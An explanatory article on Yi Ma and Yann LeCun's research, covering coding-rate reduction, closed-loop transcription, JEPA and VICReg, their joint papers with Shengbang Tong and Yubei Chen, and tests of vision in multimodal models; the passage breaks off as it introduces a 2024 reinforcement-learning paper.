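# Yi Ma and Yann LeCun: shared collaborators, joint papers and criticism of large language models

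## Two proposals of 2022: closed-loop compression and predictive world models

Yi Ma and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who study how machines can learn from images and other sensory data. Ma, a professor at the University of Hong Kong and the University of California, Berkeley, has a background in computer vision and the mathematics of high-dimensional data. LeCun, a professor at New York University, helped develop the convolutional networks behind modern image recognition. He led AI research at Meta for years and now works at AMI Labs, which he co-founded. The two have written papers together, mostly through two younger researchers, Shengbang Tong and Yubei Chen. Both say publicly that large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting text, will not reach human-level intelligence. In the summer of 2022, within weeks of each other, each described at length his own approach to reaching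 it.

The two proposals share some vocabulary. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers. Researchers call the numbers features and the list a representation. A decoder turns features back into an image. In self-supervised learning, the training data have no labels, and the network learns from a task built from the data, such as predicting a hidden part of a picture from the rest or giving two crops of one picture similar features. An encoder can do the cropping task perfectly without learning anything, by giving every input the same features. This failure is called collapse, and much of the mathematics in both programmes is meant to prevent it.

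### What to learn: parsimony and the coding rate

Ma wrote his proposal, *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022), with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao and the computer scientist Heung-Yeung Shum. It puts forward two principles. The first, parsimony, concerns what to learn, and holds that a system should find the low-dimensional structure in its observations and store it in the most compact and orderly form. The second, self-consistency, concerns how to learn it, and holds that the system should check its stored version by regenerating what it observed.

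Photographs of a single rotating pen show what "low-dimensional" means here. Each photograph has millions of pixels, so it is one point in a space of millions of dimensions, but together the photographs trace out only a one-dimensional curve, because only the angle changes. Ma and colleagues hold that without such structure there would be nothing to learn, since no new observation would usefully resemble an old one. They want each class of object to occupy its own flat subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), with the subspaces at right angles to one another. They do not seek the shortest possible code, because it is intractable to compute and would be unstructured.

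To train a network towards that arrangement they need a number that says how close it is. The number starts from the coding rate, which measures the volume that a set of features fills:

R(Z) = ½ log det( I + d/(Nε²) · ZZᵀ )

Z is a table with one column for each of N inputs and one row for each of d features. Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped, and ZZᵀ is a d-by-d table that summarizes how far the features extend in each direction. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant, det, multiplies the extents along the independent directions into something like a volume. ε is the allowed error. Ma and colleagues explain the rate by asking how many balls of radius ε would fit into the space the features span. The logarithm of that number is roughly how many bits are needed to record one feature vector to within ε.

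A large volume alone is no virtue, since random noise fills a great deal of space. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, a paper from Ma's group, therefore proposed maximizing a difference, the rate reduction:

ΔR(Z) = R(Z) − [ (N₁/N) · R(Z₁) + … + (Nₖ/N) · R(Zₖ) ]

Here the inputs fall into k groups, for instance cats, dogs and cars. Zⱼ holds the features of group j, Nⱼ is the number of inputs in it, and R(Zⱼ) uses Nⱼ where the first formula has N. The first term rewards features that spread out as a whole. The bracket penalizes groups that are themselves spread out. (The 2022 position paper writes the bracket as a plain average over groups, which comes to the same thing when the groups are equally large.)

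A small example has two features (d = 2), four inputs (N = 4), ε² = 0.5 and two groups of two, the first at the point (1, 0) and the second at (0, 1). The multiplier d/(Nε²) is 2/(4 × 0.5) = 1, and both diagonal entries of ZZᵀ are 2. Adding I makes them 3, so the determinant is 9, and half its natural logarithm is 1.099. Within each group the multiplier is 2/(2 × 0.5) = 2. For the first group, ZⱼZⱼᵀ has 2 and 0 on its diagonal, so the determinant is 5 × 1 = 5 and the rate is 0.805. The second group has the same rate. The rate reduction is the difference, 0.294, and other arrangements of the same four points give a smaller reduction.

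| Arrangement of the four points | Rate of all features | Average rate of the groups | Rate reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group at (1, 0), the other at (0, 1) | 1.099 | 0.805 | 0.294 |
| The groups 45 degrees apart | 0.973 | 0.805 | 0.168 |
| All four points at (1, 0) | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Each group has one point at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 |

The third row shows collapse and scores zero. The fourth row also scores zero. Its features are as spread out as those in the first row, but the groups can't be told apart from them any better than chance. The comparison is fair only because every point lies at distance 1 from the origin. Without a fixed scale, a network could raise its score just by making all its features larger.

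The two points of a group coincide in this example, but the score would be the same if one of them moved from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The objective favors keeping a group on its line, and the points may differ along it. With more features, each group can have a plane or something larger. Ma and colleagues contrast this with cross-entropy, the usual objective for training classifiers, which tends to reduce each class to a single point and discard whatever distinguishes one cat from another. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, features trained with rate reduction alone were also significantly more robust to wrong labels than features trained with cross-entropy.

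Ma's group also uses the formula to design networks. Starting from the raw data, one can repeatedly adjust the features in the direction that raises the rate reduction. Each adjustment looks much like one layer of a ResNet, a standard image network. The group calls a network built this way ReduNet, and the purpose of its layers is known in advance. Ma and colleagues suggest that transformers, the networks behind LLMs, do something similar, because an approximation of the same step has the form of the transformer's attention operation. They rightly call this a conjecture. The approximation replaces 1/(1 + a) with 1 − a, which works only when a is small. In the four-point example a is 2, so the approximation gives −1 instead of 1/3. A similarity between formulas is also weak evidence about what a trained transformer computes.

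### How to learn: the closed loop

Parsimony leaves a gap. Nothing in the rate reduction guarantees that the features keep everything worth keeping, and the objective does not settle how many features to use. With too few the model misses structure, and with too many it may fit noise. Self-consistency is meant to close the gap, and the method that carries it out is closed-loop transcription, which Dai, Tong and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction*, had introduced some months earlier. The loop has three steps:

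X → Z → X̂ → Ẑ

The encoder turns the data X into features Z, the decoder turns Z into regenerated data X̂, and the same encoder turns X̂ into a second set of features Ẑ. Training then compares Z with Ẑ.

Comparing X with X̂ pixel by pixel instead would require a measure of image similarity that is both easy to compute and faithful to what the images show, and Dai and colleagues point out that nobody has found one. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes nearly every number in it, though the picture is the same. The standard statistical distances between sets of images do not help much either, because they become ill-defined or intractable when the data occupy a very thin region of a high-dimensional space. The rate reduction has an exact formula only for data shaped like flat subspaces or Gaussian clouds. Training pushes the features into that shape, but the pixel data do not have it.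 Ma and colleagues add an argument from biology, that a brain has access to the world only through its own encoding and so can only compare internally. They note that a colour-blind person's model of the world is unlikely to depend on matching red, green and blue values.

The comparison reuses the earlier formula, with the original and the regenerated features as the two groups:

ΔR(Z, Ẑ) = R(Z and Ẑ together) − ½ [ R(Z) + R(Ẑ) ]

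As in the four-point example, the distance is 0.294 if the original features are at (1, 0) and the regenerated ones are at (0, 1), and 0 if they coincide.

Training the decoder to make this distance small is not enough, because the encoder discards information and can give different data the same features. Suppose it records only the shadow an object casts on the floor. A decoder could rebuild every object at the wrong height, and the distance would still be zero because the shadows would match. So training also adjusts the encoder to make the distance between Z and Ẑ as large as possible, which exposes any difference that the current encoding hides. It then adjusts the decoder to remove that difference, and the two steps alternate. In the simplest case, with flat data and linear maps, a counting argument shows why this can work. If the data fill k dimensions, the data and their regenerated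 version together fill at most 2k. An encoder with more than 2k features therefore has room to keep the two apart whenever they differ.

The full game also includes the rate reduction of Z and that of Ẑ, so that the encoder keeps sorting the classes into subspaces while it looks for errors. This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, with the encoder serving as the second network.

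Dai and colleagues tested the method on standard image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and found image quality and classification competitive with GANs and related methods, and often better. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, yet the learned features of each class varied in fewer than a dozen independent directions, which fits the premise of parsimony well. The theoretical support is weaker. Ma and colleagues cite a proof that the game has the right solution when the data already lie on flat subspaces, but they say that little is known about curved ones, where real images lie.

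In *Incremental Learning of Structured Memory via Closed-Loop Transcription*, Tong, Dai and colleagues (2022) trained a fixed-size network on one class at a time. Networks usually forget old classes when they learn new ones, so training required the features of old classes to pass through the loop unchanged. Ma and colleagues describe the remaining forgetting as graceful. The result is relevant to the larger programme because Ma thinks of a world model as an agent's memory of the external world, which the agent keeps and corrects as new observations arrive. His position paper extends the idea to three-dimensional vision and decision-making, but it calls those parts speculative and acknowledges that the two principles do not explain symbolic or logical reasoning.

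### LeCun's architecture: planning with a world model

LeCun treats a world model primarily as a tool for acting. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) begins by asking why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines with far more practice still drive less reliably. He argues that people already know how objects move before their first lesson, and can foresee, without trying it, that taking a bend too fast ends badly. He calls the document a position paper and does not claim to have originated most of its ideas. The contribution he claims is mainly the way he combines them.

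LeCun's design has six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts later states. A cost module gives each state a single number, which LeCun likens to discomfort. The designers fix one part of that module, which holds the basic drives, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, an actor proposes actions, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the current task.

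Planning is a search over possible sequences of actions. Perception supplies a starting state, and the actor proposes a sequence. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the next state, and so on to the end of the sequence. The cost module adds up the costs of all the predicted states. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can calculate how a slight change in any action would change the total cost, and use this to improve the whole sequence step by step. It then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the new state and replans. Engineers have long used this scheme, called model-predictive control, but LeCun's world model is learned rather than built from an engineer's equations. Since such planning is slow, he adds a second network that learns to imitate the planner's choices and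 can later choose actions immediately.

All this depends on a world model good enough to plan with, and LeCun considers building one the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He thinks a model that predicts video pixel by pixel won't work, because it wastes its capacity on details that are unpredictable and irrelevant to planning, such as the texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind or the ripples on a pond.

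### JEPA and the guard against collapse

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let x be what the system has seen and y what is missing or comes next. Two encoders turn them into features s_x and s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x. Training reduces the error

E(x, y, z) = D( s_y, Pred(s_x, z) )

where D is a distance. The encoder of y can drop whatever is unpredictable, so the leaves need never enter the calculation. The price is that a JEPA has no decoder and cannot show anyone the future it predicts.

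The remaining symbol, z, is a latent variable (unrelated to Ma's Z) that represents what the system cannot infer from x. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road. The features of the scene determine the car's position and speed a few seconds later, except for whether it turns left or right. If z is 0 for left and 1 for right, the predictor gives a sharp prediction for each turn, where a model without z might give a blurred average of both. During training, when y is known, the system picks the z that fits best. During planning, it tries several values of z and can look for actions that turn out well under all of them.

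A JEPA can collapse in two ways. The encoders may produce constant features, which are trivial to predict, or z may carry so much information that the predictor copies the answer from z without using x. LeCun proposes to prevent the second kind of collapse by restricting z, for instance to a few discrete values, though he leaves open which restriction is best. Two kinds of methods address the first. Contrastive methods push apart the features of mismatched pairs, but LeCun argues against relying on them because the number of pairs required may grow exponentially with the number of features. He prefers methods that control the statistics of the features directly, and describes VICReg in the most detail.

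Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, make two altered versions of each image by random cropping and colour changes, encode both, and add up three penalties:

- Invariance: the average squared distance between the features of the two versions. This is the task itself, and on its own it would permit collapse.
- Variance: for each feature, the shortfall of its standard deviation below 1, measured over a batch of images. A feature that is the same for every image pays the full penalty.
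- Covariance: the squared covariance between each pair of different features. This stops the network from satisfying the variance term by repeating one piece of information many times.

The weights in the main experiments were 25, 25 and 1. If all four points of the earlier example sit at (1, 0), both features have zero spread and the variance penalty is almost at its maximum of 1. If the points sit at the four corners (±1, ±1), the variance and covariance penalties are both zero. VICReg and rate reduction both penalize mapping all points to the same place, but VICReg's variance and covariance terms do not use groups.

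Bardes and colleagues trained a standard network this way on ImageNet without labels, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its fixed features. The probe chose the right class out of 1,000 for 73.2% of test images. The same network trained with labels reached 76.5%, and the best rival self-supervised method in their comparison reached 75.3%. With labels for only 1% of the images, fine-tuning the VICReg network gave 54.8%, against 25.4% for training from labels alone. So the guard against collapse works without several tricks that competing methods needed. However, the experiment tests little of the rest of the architecture. It has no latent variable, actions or planning, and its only "prediction" is that two versions of one image should have equal features.

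LeCun acknowledged that much of his 2022 proposal was unfinished. He wanted to stack JEPAs so that a lower one predicts the next moments in detail and a higher one predicts further ahead in coarser terms. For example, a commuter plans to reach the station before planning how to open the front door. He did not know whether such a stack could learn from video. He also left unsolved how the configurator would break a task into subgoals, and called that module "the most mysterious" part. The paper reports no experiment with the whole system. It already includes a short version of his case against LLMs. He writes that predicting the next word works because a model can assign a probability to every word in a dictionary, but that no such list exists for the possible next frames of a video. He also thought that models without latent variables could not search for a good course of action.

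### What each paper cites of the other

Each man knew the other's programme. In his review of related work, LeCun lists maximal coding rate reduction, citing the closed-loop paper by Dai and colleagues, among the methods that prevent collapse by maximizing the information in the features. He puts it in the same class as VICReg, the class he recommends. Ma and colleagues cite LeCun's position paper when discussing perception and decision-making as parts of an autonomous system, and their afterword names LeCun among the researchers whose discussions partly motivated them to write. These mentions are brief, and neither paper discusses or disputes the other's architecture. LeCun does not discuss the decoder that Ma's second principle requires. Of the younger researchers, LeCun thanks Yubei Chen and cites Tong as second author of the closed-loop paper.

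Both proposals have developed since the summer of 2022. The first step was a version of the closed loop that needs no labels, with both Ma and LeCun among its authors. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents the rate reduction as the measure of a good representation, and *Radial-VCReg* (2026) extends VICReg by pushing the features towards a Gaussian distribution. Larger changes came with SimDINO on Ma's side and with V-JEPA 2 and LeJEPA on LeCun's.

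## 2022 to 2023: shared collaborators and joint papers on learning from images

Shengbang (Peter) Tong, one of two younger researchers who connect Ma's group with LeCun's, has studied under both men. Tong was an undergraduate at Berkeley and, in *Peter Tong Resume*, lists research with Ma from June 2021 to May 2023. That period overlaps with a summer at New York University under LeCun and Yubei Chen in 2022. Tong began a doctorate there in August 2023, with LeCun and Saining Xie as advisers.

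Chen is a shared collaborator. His doctorate is also from Berkeley, but his adviser was Bruno Olshausen, a computational neuroscientist. His 2020 dissertation, *The Sparse Manifold Transform and Unsupervised Learning for Signal Representation*, lists Olshausen as committee chair and Michael Lustig and Pieter Abbeel as the other members. Ma is not on the committee or in the acknowledgments. According to UC Davis' *New Assistant Professor Yubei Chen Pursues Dreams of AI*, Chen worked under LeCun as a postdoctoral researcher from 2020 and then joined the Davis faculty. When the first joint paper appeared in 2022, he was at Meta and New York University.

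### Ma's coding rate in a paper without Ma

*Neural Manifold Clustering and Embedding* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used rate reduction, a mathematical method from Ma's work, to sort unlabelled images into groups. LeCun was one of its four authors, and the paper appeared in January 2022, before he and Ma had published together.

Rate reduction compares the volume of all features with the average volume of the groups, so it needs groups to begin with. Li and colleagues had the network assign each image a group as well as a list of features. Without further constraints, a flexible network can group the data in almost any way, and one such network divided two intertwined spirals of points more or less arbitrarily. Li and colleagues therefore made two altered versions of each input and required the network to give them the same group and similar features. The groups then depend on which alterations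 are chosen. If the alterations change the colours of a photograph but leave the object recognizable, the network tends to group photographs by object. This helps explain why features learned with rate reduction, without labels, are good for clustering, a question Yu and colleagues had left open in 2020.

The full objective proved hard to train from scratch. Early in training the groups are wrong, and the penalty on their volume roughly cancels the reward for a large total volume. Li and colleagues therefore began with a stage that has no groups at all:

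maximize R(Z) + λ · (similarity between the two versions of each image)

R(Z) is the coding rate of all the features, and the number λ sets how much similarity counts. Li and colleagues argue that this objective has, in the limit, the same goal as VICReg. The determinant shows why. The rate is a sum of terms ½ log(1 + c·e), one for each independent direction, where e is the extent of the features in that direction and c is a constant. Every feature vector has length 1, so the extents add up to a fixed total. The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so the sum is largest when all directions get an equal share. Equal shares mean that the features have equal spread and are uncorrelated, which is also what VICReg's variance and covariance penalties reward. (The match is not exact. VICReg subtracts each feature's average first, and the coding rate does not.)

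The four-point example also works here if each group of two points stands for two versions of one image. With both versions of one image at (1, 0) and both versions of the other at (0, 1), the versions agree and the rate is 1.099, so this arrangement scores well on both terms. If all four points collapse to (1, 0), the versions still agree but the rate drops to 0.805. If each image has one version at each place, the rate is again 1.099 but the versions no longer agree.

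With the groups added back in a later stage, the method misplaced 11.5% of the pictures in COIL-100, a collection showing 100 objects. The best competing method misplaced 20.7%.

### The sparse manifold transform

The first paper with both Ma and LeCun as authors came in September 2022 and grew out of Chen's doctoral work. Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018), in *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, had described a way to turn the tangled changes in a natural video into simple paths through a space of features. Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, adapted it to still images. They wanted a "white-box" method, one whose every step a person can inspect, and asked how close it could come to deep networks. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

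1. Cut each 32-by-32 image into its 729 overlapping patches of 6 by 6 pixels, and rescale them so that no common pattern of brightness dominates.
2. Compare each patch with a dictionary of up to 65,536 patches drawn at random from the training images. Write 1 for each dictionary patch that is similar enough and 0 for the others. The result is a long list, mostly zeros, which is why the features are called sparse.
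3. Multiply that list by a matrix P, which shortens it to 384 numbers.
4. Average the short lists over nearby positions and join the averages into one representation of the image.

Only P has to be learned, by solving

minimize Σ ‖Pαᵢ − Pαⱼ‖²  subject to  P · E[ααᵀ] · Pᵀ = I

Here αᵢ and αⱼ are the sparse lists of two patches from the same image, and E is an average over all patches. The first part pulls patches of one image together. The constraint keeps the 384 new features equal in scale and uncorrelated, which rules out a P that sends every patch to the same point. A standard eigenvector calculation finds P in one pass over the data.

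Pulling together patches that look nothing alike can be useful. For example, an animal's leg and head often occur far apart in the same photograph, and that fact helps in recognizing animals. Chen and colleagues compare this with words. "Seattle" and "Dallas" can get similar features without often appearing together, because they appear in similar contexts.

They tested the representation with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image according to the training images most similar to it. They compared it with representations from VICReg and the contrastive method SimCLR, each used to train a standard network (ResNet-18) for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training images.

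| Colour changes during training | Sparse manifold transform | SimCLR | VICReg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 68.3% | 70.2% |
| Greyscale images only | 78.9% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Colour and greyscale | 83.2% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Full set | not tested | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Chen and colleagues describe the 81.1% as achieved without data augmentation (altered copies of the images), but the training set included mirror images, so "without colour augmentation" is more accurate. Their method's lead over the networks is large in the first row, but it disappears once the networks are trained with the colour changes they depend on. Chen and colleagues found no simple way to add the full set to their own method. Its advantage is clearer when data are scarce. With 1,000 training images and no colour changes, a version with a smaller dictionary scored 58.7% and SimCLR scored 28.9%.

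Accuracy also depends on the neighbour rule. When Chen and colleagues replaced the rule with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation and ignores neighbours, accuracy fell from 79.4% to 59.9% with the same number of features.

They call the method the simplest form of VICReg. Neighbouring patches replace two altered versions of an image, the dictionary replaces the deep encoder, and the constraint replaces the variance and covariance penalties. The derivation is looser than that description suggests, because it gives VICReg's three terms equal weight, changes the variance penalty slightly and then treats the penalties as a strict constraint. Penalties allow some correlation between features if it brings the representations of neighbouring patches closer together, but the constraint doesn't. Chen and colleagues also say that they still need to try larger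 datasets such as ImageNet and stack more layers.

### A closed loop without labels

A month later, a joint paper appeared that was much closer to Ma's programme. In *Unsupervised Learning of Structured Representations via Closed-Loop Transcription*, Tong, Dai and colleagues (2022) set out to train the closed loop without labels, using a method they named U-CTRL. The paper's authors included Tong, Xili Dai and Ma from the earlier closed-loop work, and Zengyi Li, Chen and LeCun from the clustering paper.

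The earlier loop had a flaw that matters most when there are no labels. It compared the original features Z with the regenerated features Ẑ as whole sets, and the distance was zero whenever the two sets had the same covariance. Suppose the features of two cars are at (1, 0) and those of two horses are at (0, 1). If the decoder turns every car into a horse and every horse into a car, there are still two points at each place, so the distance is zero. In the earlier experiments, a car could come out of the decoder as a horse.

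Tong and colleagues added two constraints for each image:

- Self-consistency: the features of the image must match those of its own regenerated version.
- Invariance: the features of the image must match those of an altered version, for instance a crop with changed colours.

They also added the coding rate of all the features, as Li and colleagues had done, to spread different images apart. The encoder tries to maximize, and the decoder to minimize,

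R(Z) + ΔR(Z, Ẑ)

while both respect the constraints, which become penalties in actual training. For a single pair of feature vectors, Tong and colleagues note, a plain squared distance or a cosine can replace the costly determinant. That makes the invariance penalty nearly the same as VICReg's. The decoder is the main departure from LeCun's architecture, but the training never compares pixels.

A linear probe on the learned features was right for 87.4% of CIFAR-10 test images. BYOL, a method in which one network learns to predict the features of a slowly changing copy of itself, reached 88.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gap was wider, at 55.2% against 58.1%. U-CTRL's encoder was smaller, with 4 to 6 million parameters against about 11 million in a ResNet-18, and unlike BYOL it comes with a decoder that can produce images. Removing parts of the objective shows how much each contributes:

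| Version of U-CTRL | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Without the invariance constraint | 57.8% |
| Without the self-consistency constraint | 64.4% |
| Without R(Z) | 52.2% |
| Without ΔR(Z, Ẑ) | 83.6% |
| The earlier loop, with none of the additions | 59.9% |

Each constraint helps little without the other. The original contest between encoder and decoder, ΔR(Z, Ẑ), adds less than four points here, but it helps more on classes the encoder wasn't trained on. When Tong and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 and fitted the probe on CIFAR-100, U-CTRL scored 48.1%, compared with 43.7% for BYOL and 41.8% for U-CTRL without the contest. They suggest that an encoder keeps more information about each image when the image has to be regenerated from its output.

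The rival methods may have had too little training for this comparison to establish that the loop transfers better. All methods ran for 400 epochs or the equivalent. In the EMP-SSL experiments the following year, BYOL trained for 1,000 epochs with tuned settings and reached 55.2% on the same transfer.

The features also clustered by class. Without labels, a small added network grouped the CIFAR-10 images with 79.9% accuracy, and the decoder could then generate new images from any chosen group. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, where lower is better, U-CTRL scored 17.4 and the best rival 18.0. This gain is modest, although the abstract describes the result as significantly better.

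### EMP-SSL: fewer epochs, more crops

The third joint paper, *EMP-SSL* (April 2023), has only four authors, Tong, Chen, Ma and LeCun. It addresses a practical problem with self-supervised methods, which typically need hundreds of epochs, while training with labels reaches 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in fewer than ten. *FroSSL*, by Skean, Dhakal and colleagues, later addressed the same problem.

The proposed cure came from earlier work by Chen, LeCun and others, who had concluded that these methods succeed mainly by learning which small patches occur together in images. The sparse manifold transform uses the same idea. If that is what a network has to learn, two crops per image is a slow way to teach it. EMP-SSL takes up to 200. For CIFAR-10 each crop is 16 by 16 pixels, enlarged to 32 by 32 and altered in the same ways as in VICReg. A ResNet-18 with a small additional network encodes the crops,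 and training maximizes

(1/n) · Σ [ R(Zᵢ) + λ · D(Zᵢ, Z̄) ]

where n is the number of crops per image. Zᵢ holds the features of crop number i from every image in the batch, and Z̄ holds each image's average over all its crops. D is the cosine similarity, so the second term pulls every crop towards the average of its own image. The coding rate keeps different images apart and so prevents collapse. After training, the average over 128 crops represents an image.

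After one epoch, a linear probe on these features reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Five established methods reached between 91.0% and 92.6% after 1,000 epochs. The one-epoch result was weaker on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with larger images than CIFAR-10. EMP-SSL reached 58.5% there after one epoch and 78.9% after ten, compared with 80.2% for BYOL after 400.

One epoch with 200 crops is a lot of work, however. A method that uses two crops per image needs 100 epochs to encode as many. Tong and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach 90% on CIFAR-10 with two A100 graphics processors, and dividing by the number of epochs gives the cost of each pass:

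| Method | Epochs | Total minutes | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMP-SSL, 200 crops | 5 | 142 | 28.4 |
| EMP-SSL, 20 crops | 8 | 35 | 4.4 |
| BYOL | 310 | 142 | 0.46 |
| VICReg | 587 | 308 | 0.52 |

With 200 crops, EMP-SSL needed 62 times fewer epochs than BYOL but took exactly as much time. The version with 20 crops is better evidence of a real saving, since it took about a quarter of BYOL's time and a ninth of VICReg's. That saving is useful but far smaller than the hundredfold reduction suggested by the epoch count. Needing fewer passes could still matter for a system that sees its data only once, as a robot might, if it can keep each image long enough to take many crops.

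After 30 epochs, EMP-SSL reached 93.4%, slightly above BYOL's 92.6%. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over crops at test time may give their method an advantage of up to 1.5 points, so this lead means little. The transfer results are stronger. Trained on CIFAR-10 and probed on CIFAR-100, EMP-SSL scored 64.8%, compared with 55.2% for the best rival. Tong and colleagues suspect that long training makes the other methods overfit, but they did not establish the cause.

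### One objective, two descriptions

Tong and colleagues describe the EMP-SSL objective as a variant of rate reduction and as a generalization of VICReg and similar methods. Both descriptions are reasonably accurate.

EMP-SSL's objective can be derived from rate reduction by treating each image as a group whose members are its crops. It keeps the reward for a large total volume but replaces the penalty on volume within groups with cosine similarity, which also draws the crops of an image together. The coding rate is the same whether two crops coincide or lie at opposite ends of a line through the origin, whereas cosine similarity is higher when they coincide. The objective can also be derived from VICReg by replacing the variance and covariance penalties with the coding rate, and the two versions of each image with n crops.

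By 2023 the two groups had a common answer to the problem of collapse, but this is a narrower agreement than a common theory of intelligence. EMP-SSL has no groups larger than a single image, so nothing in its objective gives each class the separate subspace described by Ma's principle of parsimony. It has no decoder, and so no check of self-consistency. It also lacks the predictor that a JEPA uses to infer the missing part of an input from the observed part. U-CTRL does have a decoder, but none of the three joint methods was tried on video, actions or planning, which are central to LeCun's proposal. Most of the test images were 32 or 64 pixels across, and the largest network was a ResNet-18.

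### The joint papers by date

Ma and LeCun wrote two more papers together in 2024, *Eyes Wide Shut?* and *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, both about models that combine images and text. Tong or Chen co-wrote each of the five joint papers.

| First posted | Paper | Published at | Connecting author |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* | ICLR 2023 | Chen |
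| October 2022 | *Unsupervised Learning of Structured Representations via Closed-Loop Transcription* | CPAL 2024 | Tong and Chen |
| April 2023 | *EMP-SSL* | Preprint only | Tong and Chen |
| January 2024 | *Eyes Wide Shut?* | CVPR 2024 | Tong |
| May 2024 | *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models* | NeurIPS 2024 | Tong |

Neither dblp's *Yi Ma 0001* nor the University of Hong Kong's *Publications of Professor Yi Ma* lists a joint paper by Ma and LeCun after May 2024. The newest entries date from January 2025 in dblp's list and from 2024 in the university's, so the evidence reaches only to early 2025. Ma continued to work with the younger researchers without LeCun, publishing with Chen in February 2024 and with Tong in January 2025.

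## 2024 to 2026: joint tests of multimodal models and the public case against LLMs

The two joint papers of 2024 are about multimodal models, which are LLMs with an image encoder attached. Most of these models use a pretrained encoder and a small adapter that passes the encoder's features to the language model. If the encoder gives two different pictures nearly the same features, the language model can hardly tell them apart, however well it reasons. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which Tong wrote with Zhuang Liu, Yuexiang Zhai, Ma, LeCun and Saining Xie, examined how often simple questions expose this weakness.

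### Pictures that CLIP confuses

The usual encoder at the time was CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The team compared it with DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They searched two large image collections for pairs whose features had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They used these to prepare 150 pairs with 300 questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time.

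People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance, which was 25%, though GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. The other models scored below chance. That is roughly the result to expect from a model that can't tell two pictures apart, because it tends to give the same answer for both and gets the pair wrong when the right answers differ.

The team picked these pairs because CLIP confuses them, so models built on CLIP were likely to do badly. The scores therefore don't measure how often such mistakes happen with ordinary photographs. They also aren't a neutral comparison of CLIP and DINOv2, since the team used DINOv2 to help choose the pairs.

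In a second experiment, the team tested whether larger CLIP models would solve the problem. They sorted the failures into nine visual patterns, with 15 pairs for each, and tested ten models. Larger networks and more training data helped with two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". On orientation, no model got more than 26.7% of the pairs right, and the largest, with five billion parameters, got 13.3%. Whether only two patterns improved is somewhat uncertain, because each pair is worth 6.7 percentage points and three of the newer models reached 53.3% on viewpoint, compared with 13.3% and 33.3% for two versions of the original CLIP.

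As a remedy, the team mixed DINOv2's features into a multimodal model. A larger share of DINOv2 features made the model better at visual details but worse at following instructions. Interleaving them with the features of the model's original encoder, so that the language model received both, improved its vision without weakening its ability to follow instructions. This fits the interest Ma and LeCun share in learning from images directly, but the paper's criticism is of the original encoder, and the remedy keeps the language model.

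### Later tests of vision

LeCun and Tong studied the encoder again a year later, without Ma. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether image-only encoders lagged behind CLIP on questions about pictures because they were trained without captions or because they were trained on different data. They trained both kinds of encoder, at sizes from one to seven billion parameters, on the same two billion web images, using captions only for CLIP. They then attached each encoder to the same language model and tested the combination on 16 benchmarks.

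CLIP's scores largely stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, while the image-only encoders' scores kept rising. From five billion parameters, the image-only encoders could beat CLIP on average. After training on eight billion examples, the largest one also caught up with CLIP on reading text and charts, where captions ought to help most. Encoders trained on the much smaller ImageNet did not improve with size. So captions are not necessary for learning useful visual features, given enough varied images. The test still needed a language model to answer the questions, and the images came from a collection assembled for CLIP.

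Newer multimodal models make far fewer elementary mistakes. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text.

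This benchmark also has a selection effect. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 failed it at least once in four tries. That makes the high scores more impressive, but the share of errors due to perception then depends partly on which questions survived. *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead selected its 2,876 visual questions by confirming that people can solve them, regardless of how models perform. Models showed consistent weaknesses there too. Perception therefore remains a weak point, though the near-total failures of 2024 don't reflect how models perform in late 2026.

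### A language model that learns to act

In the other joint paper of 2024, *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues used trial, error and reward to train a vision-language model with seven billion parameters to make better decisions.

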